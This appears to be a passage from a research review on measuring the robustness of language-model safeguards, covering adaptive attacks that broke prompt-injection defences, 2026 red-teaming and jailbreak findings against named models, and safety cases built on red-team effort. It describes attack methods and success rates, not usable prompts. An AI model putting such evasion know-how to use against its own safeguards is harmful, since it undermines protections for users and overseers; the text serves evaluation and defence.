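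Nasr and colleagues used four attack methods. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, they scored each prompt that a language model proposed and updated the model's weights to raise its scores. In the search attack, they kept a pool of earlier attempts and prompted a language model to improve on them, using up to 800 queries per case. For the human attack, they held a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

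They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which the text a model reads may contain planted instructions. One, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist such instructions, and the other seven are added to an existing model. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. For these seven, the table gives attack success rates, in percent, on two models, first for AgentDojo's fixed attack and then for the search attack.

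| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so its failure could not show that any defence helped. The search attack succeeded in three quarters of the undefended cases, and half of those successes took 58 queries or fewer. On a third model, Llama 3.3, the search attack beat the MELON defence 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

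Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness. Their figures for GPT-5 Mini support this less clearly, since Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Chance may explain part of the difference, because they ran the search once per case and report that results varied greatly between runs.

The five defences outside the table did no better. Three of them, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model to resist known attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every test against the first two. The search attack succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Data Sentinel checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key. It had almost never missed an attack in its original evaluation, but the reinforcement-learning attack evaded it every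 time. RPO adds a protective text to the prompt. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it in 98% of cases, and the gradient attack in 96%.

Nasr and colleagues ran the gradient attack on only one defence, RPO, so their paper does not rank gradient attacks against other attacks in general. On RPO, the gradient attack did almost as well as reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.

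Human participants found attacks that the search attack missed. In the 29 cases that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. Part of the gap arises because up to about 500 people tried each case, while the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

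Most individual human attempts failed. With Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, about one submission in 500 worked. If submissions were independent, a red team that stopped after 100 would find no successful attack 82% of the time.

### How far proofs reach

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the cases they had chosen. In these systems, such as CaMeL, the model decides what actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so the text cannot change the plan. The guarantee comes from the program around the model and requires no proof about the neural network. It works only for tasks that the model can plan in advance, and a planted instruction might still distort the content the plan calls for, such as a summary.

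Proofs about the networks themselves are still far from covering a full language model. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, while the safeNLP classifier in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe had about 4,000. The winning verifier left many problems undecided on vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, even though these transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters.

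A larger difficulty is that verification requires a formula for the property, and nobody has one for "this reply would not help a criminal". One could use a second network as the judge and try to prove that it would approve every reply, but such a proof would not rule out harmful replies that the judge approves by mistake.

### What red teams reported in 2026

Without proofs of robustness, developers describe how hard people have tried to break a model. Their claims usually concern universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, because a narrow jailbreak may be of little use to an attacker.

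Fable 5 is the best-documented recent case of failed attacks on a language model. Before releasing it on 9 June 2026, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. SecurityWeek reported that participants spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and had not found one either.

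Within three days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes how Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality quickly enough.

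Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor jailbreak, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. On this account, the earlier claim was still true, because nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But the claim covered little, since thousands of hours of red-teaming had not ruled out a bypass that the government considered serious enough to justify action against the model.

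Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. The 99% figure measures performance against an attack the developers already knew about. MetaSecAlign's developers had also reported excellent results against known attacks.

0DIN, which runs its own bug bounty, also found weaknesses when it tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on successive Anthropic models. Of these jailbreaks, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The fall probably reflects real progress, but the Fable 5 figure is only a lower bound because the suspension cut testing short, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks remain.

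Some of Anthropic's wording matches its evidence. It wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak "at the time of writing", and that full robustness is probably impossible for any model. But in the same announcement, it wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", referring to those of Mythos 5. The two models share an underlying network, so Fable 5 has these capabilities behind its safeguards. The statement is true in practice only if nobody can get past the safeguards, and a failed search for jailbreaks cannot establish that. Anthropic also reports that government researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but doesn't say how long they tested them or how often their attacks worked.

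When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) called the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing internal and external testing. The overview does not say how many hours the testers spent or what access they had, and refers readers to a longer system card. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results support the comparison on those tests, but do not show how long someone would need to invent an attack not in the tests.

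The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government and often gets past their safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI experts found a universal jailbreak for that model. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including in tasks where the model acts over several turns.

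### Attacker effort as a measure

AISI also reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier, at least for some kinds of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives the times as about ten minutes for the older model and seven hours for the newer one. A red team that gave up on the newer model after an hour would have reported a failed attack, even though about six more hours of work would have produced a jailbreak. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested.

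The nonprofit FAR.AI measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every field cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

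FAR.AI states that this "is not a certificate of safety". The estimate assumes an attacker who uses the toolkit without much skill, and for some models expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. It also measures the cost of finding a jailbreak, and once someone has published one, the next attacker can use it at almost no cost.

Critics of red-teaming say it can reveal flaws but never show that there are none. Nasr and colleagues come close to this view when they write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. Defenders of red-teaming reply that many real attackers have little time, money or skill, so it is useful to know how much effort an attack requires.

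Critics are right that a failed search doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists, but a failed search by capable people can support a limited claim about how much effort it takes to find one. Suppose red-teamers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour of work. If a team finds none in 1,000 hours, then by the rule of three, that rate is at most about 3 per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. Similar people using similar methods would then need at least 330 hours on average to find one.

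That is useful against a lone attacker, but less useful against many. If a million users each spend one minute trying, they spend almost 17,000 hours in total and, at 3 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, would find about 50. Most users are less skilled than a red team, but if just one succeeds and shares the method, others can use it.

The assumption of a constant rate may also fail. If every member of a red team relies on the same few ideas, the second 500 hours add little. A new method can also change the rate suddenly, as GCG did for Vicuna. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An estimate of effort should therefore include a date and a description of the attackers.

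Failed attacks are also weak evidence unless the attackers are capable and free to adapt. The fixed attack failed on GPT-5 Mini, but the search attack typically needed fewer than 60 queries when it succeeded, so the failure was not even evidence that a successful attack would take many queries.

Anthropic has proposed rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much work they take to use and how easily somebody could obtain them. The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. If a jailbroken model had found the Log4Shell vulnerability in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Amazon's method would probably also score zero if Anthropic's account is correct. Anthropic is thus proposing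 the rules for what counts as a serious failure of its own model, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft them.

### Failed attacks in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could base one on red-teaming. They accept that people will find jailbreaks and argue that the time this takes will discourage enough attackers. The argument concerns novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 for a universal jailbreak is below that limit, so the cost alone would not prevent a novice from obtaining one.

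The developer first gives a red team a list of harmful requests and records how many each member gets the model to fulfil after each amount of time. Let E(r) be the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, and Q the number of requests per day that a novice would make without safeguards. The safeguards then delay an attacker's progress according to

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

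where p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of causing large-scale harm after time t without and with the safeguards.

Suppose that 100 novices a year make an attempt, and that with an unprotected model an attempt takes 60 days and then succeeds 10% of the time. If half of them would persist for 60 days, five succeed per year on average. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days and only 5% would persist for 150, the average falls to 0.5. The developer compares the remaining risk with the risk if the model did not exist. (The published formula for the latter uses p_pre, which appears to be a slip.)

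In this calculation, a failed attack counts as time a red-teamer spent without fulfilling any requests. If no red-teamer succeeds, the recorded curve stays at zero, and the estimated risk depends on how the developer extrapolates the curve beyond the hours tested. Clymer and colleagues recognise that this extrapolation is difficult and recommend that red-teaming continue for as long as the model is in use.

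They accept the evidence only under strict conditions. The red-teamers must on average be more competent than the novices they stand in for, with at least the same resources and information. They must earn large sums for succeeding and have no shares in the company. During deployment, they should be able to buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. Their requests must represent what attackers would ask for, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those that users face. Apart from routine patching, the developer must not train the model on the red team's prompts, because the model might then learn to resist little beyond those prompts.

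The developer also has to act on what the red team finds. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, and the risk crosses the acceptable limit three months later, so a developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month has enough time. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and acknowledge that their model is simple and its inputs highly uncertain.

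*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, also accepts red-teaming as evidence for a safety case when a model has dangerous capabilities. It recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. The paper says current methods can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

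Clymer and colleagues' argument works best for harms that take an attacker weeks or months of contact with the model. If a few answers were enough to cause a disaster within days, the developer could not respond in time, and the argument would depend on nobody finding a first jailbreak. They leave such threats as an open problem.
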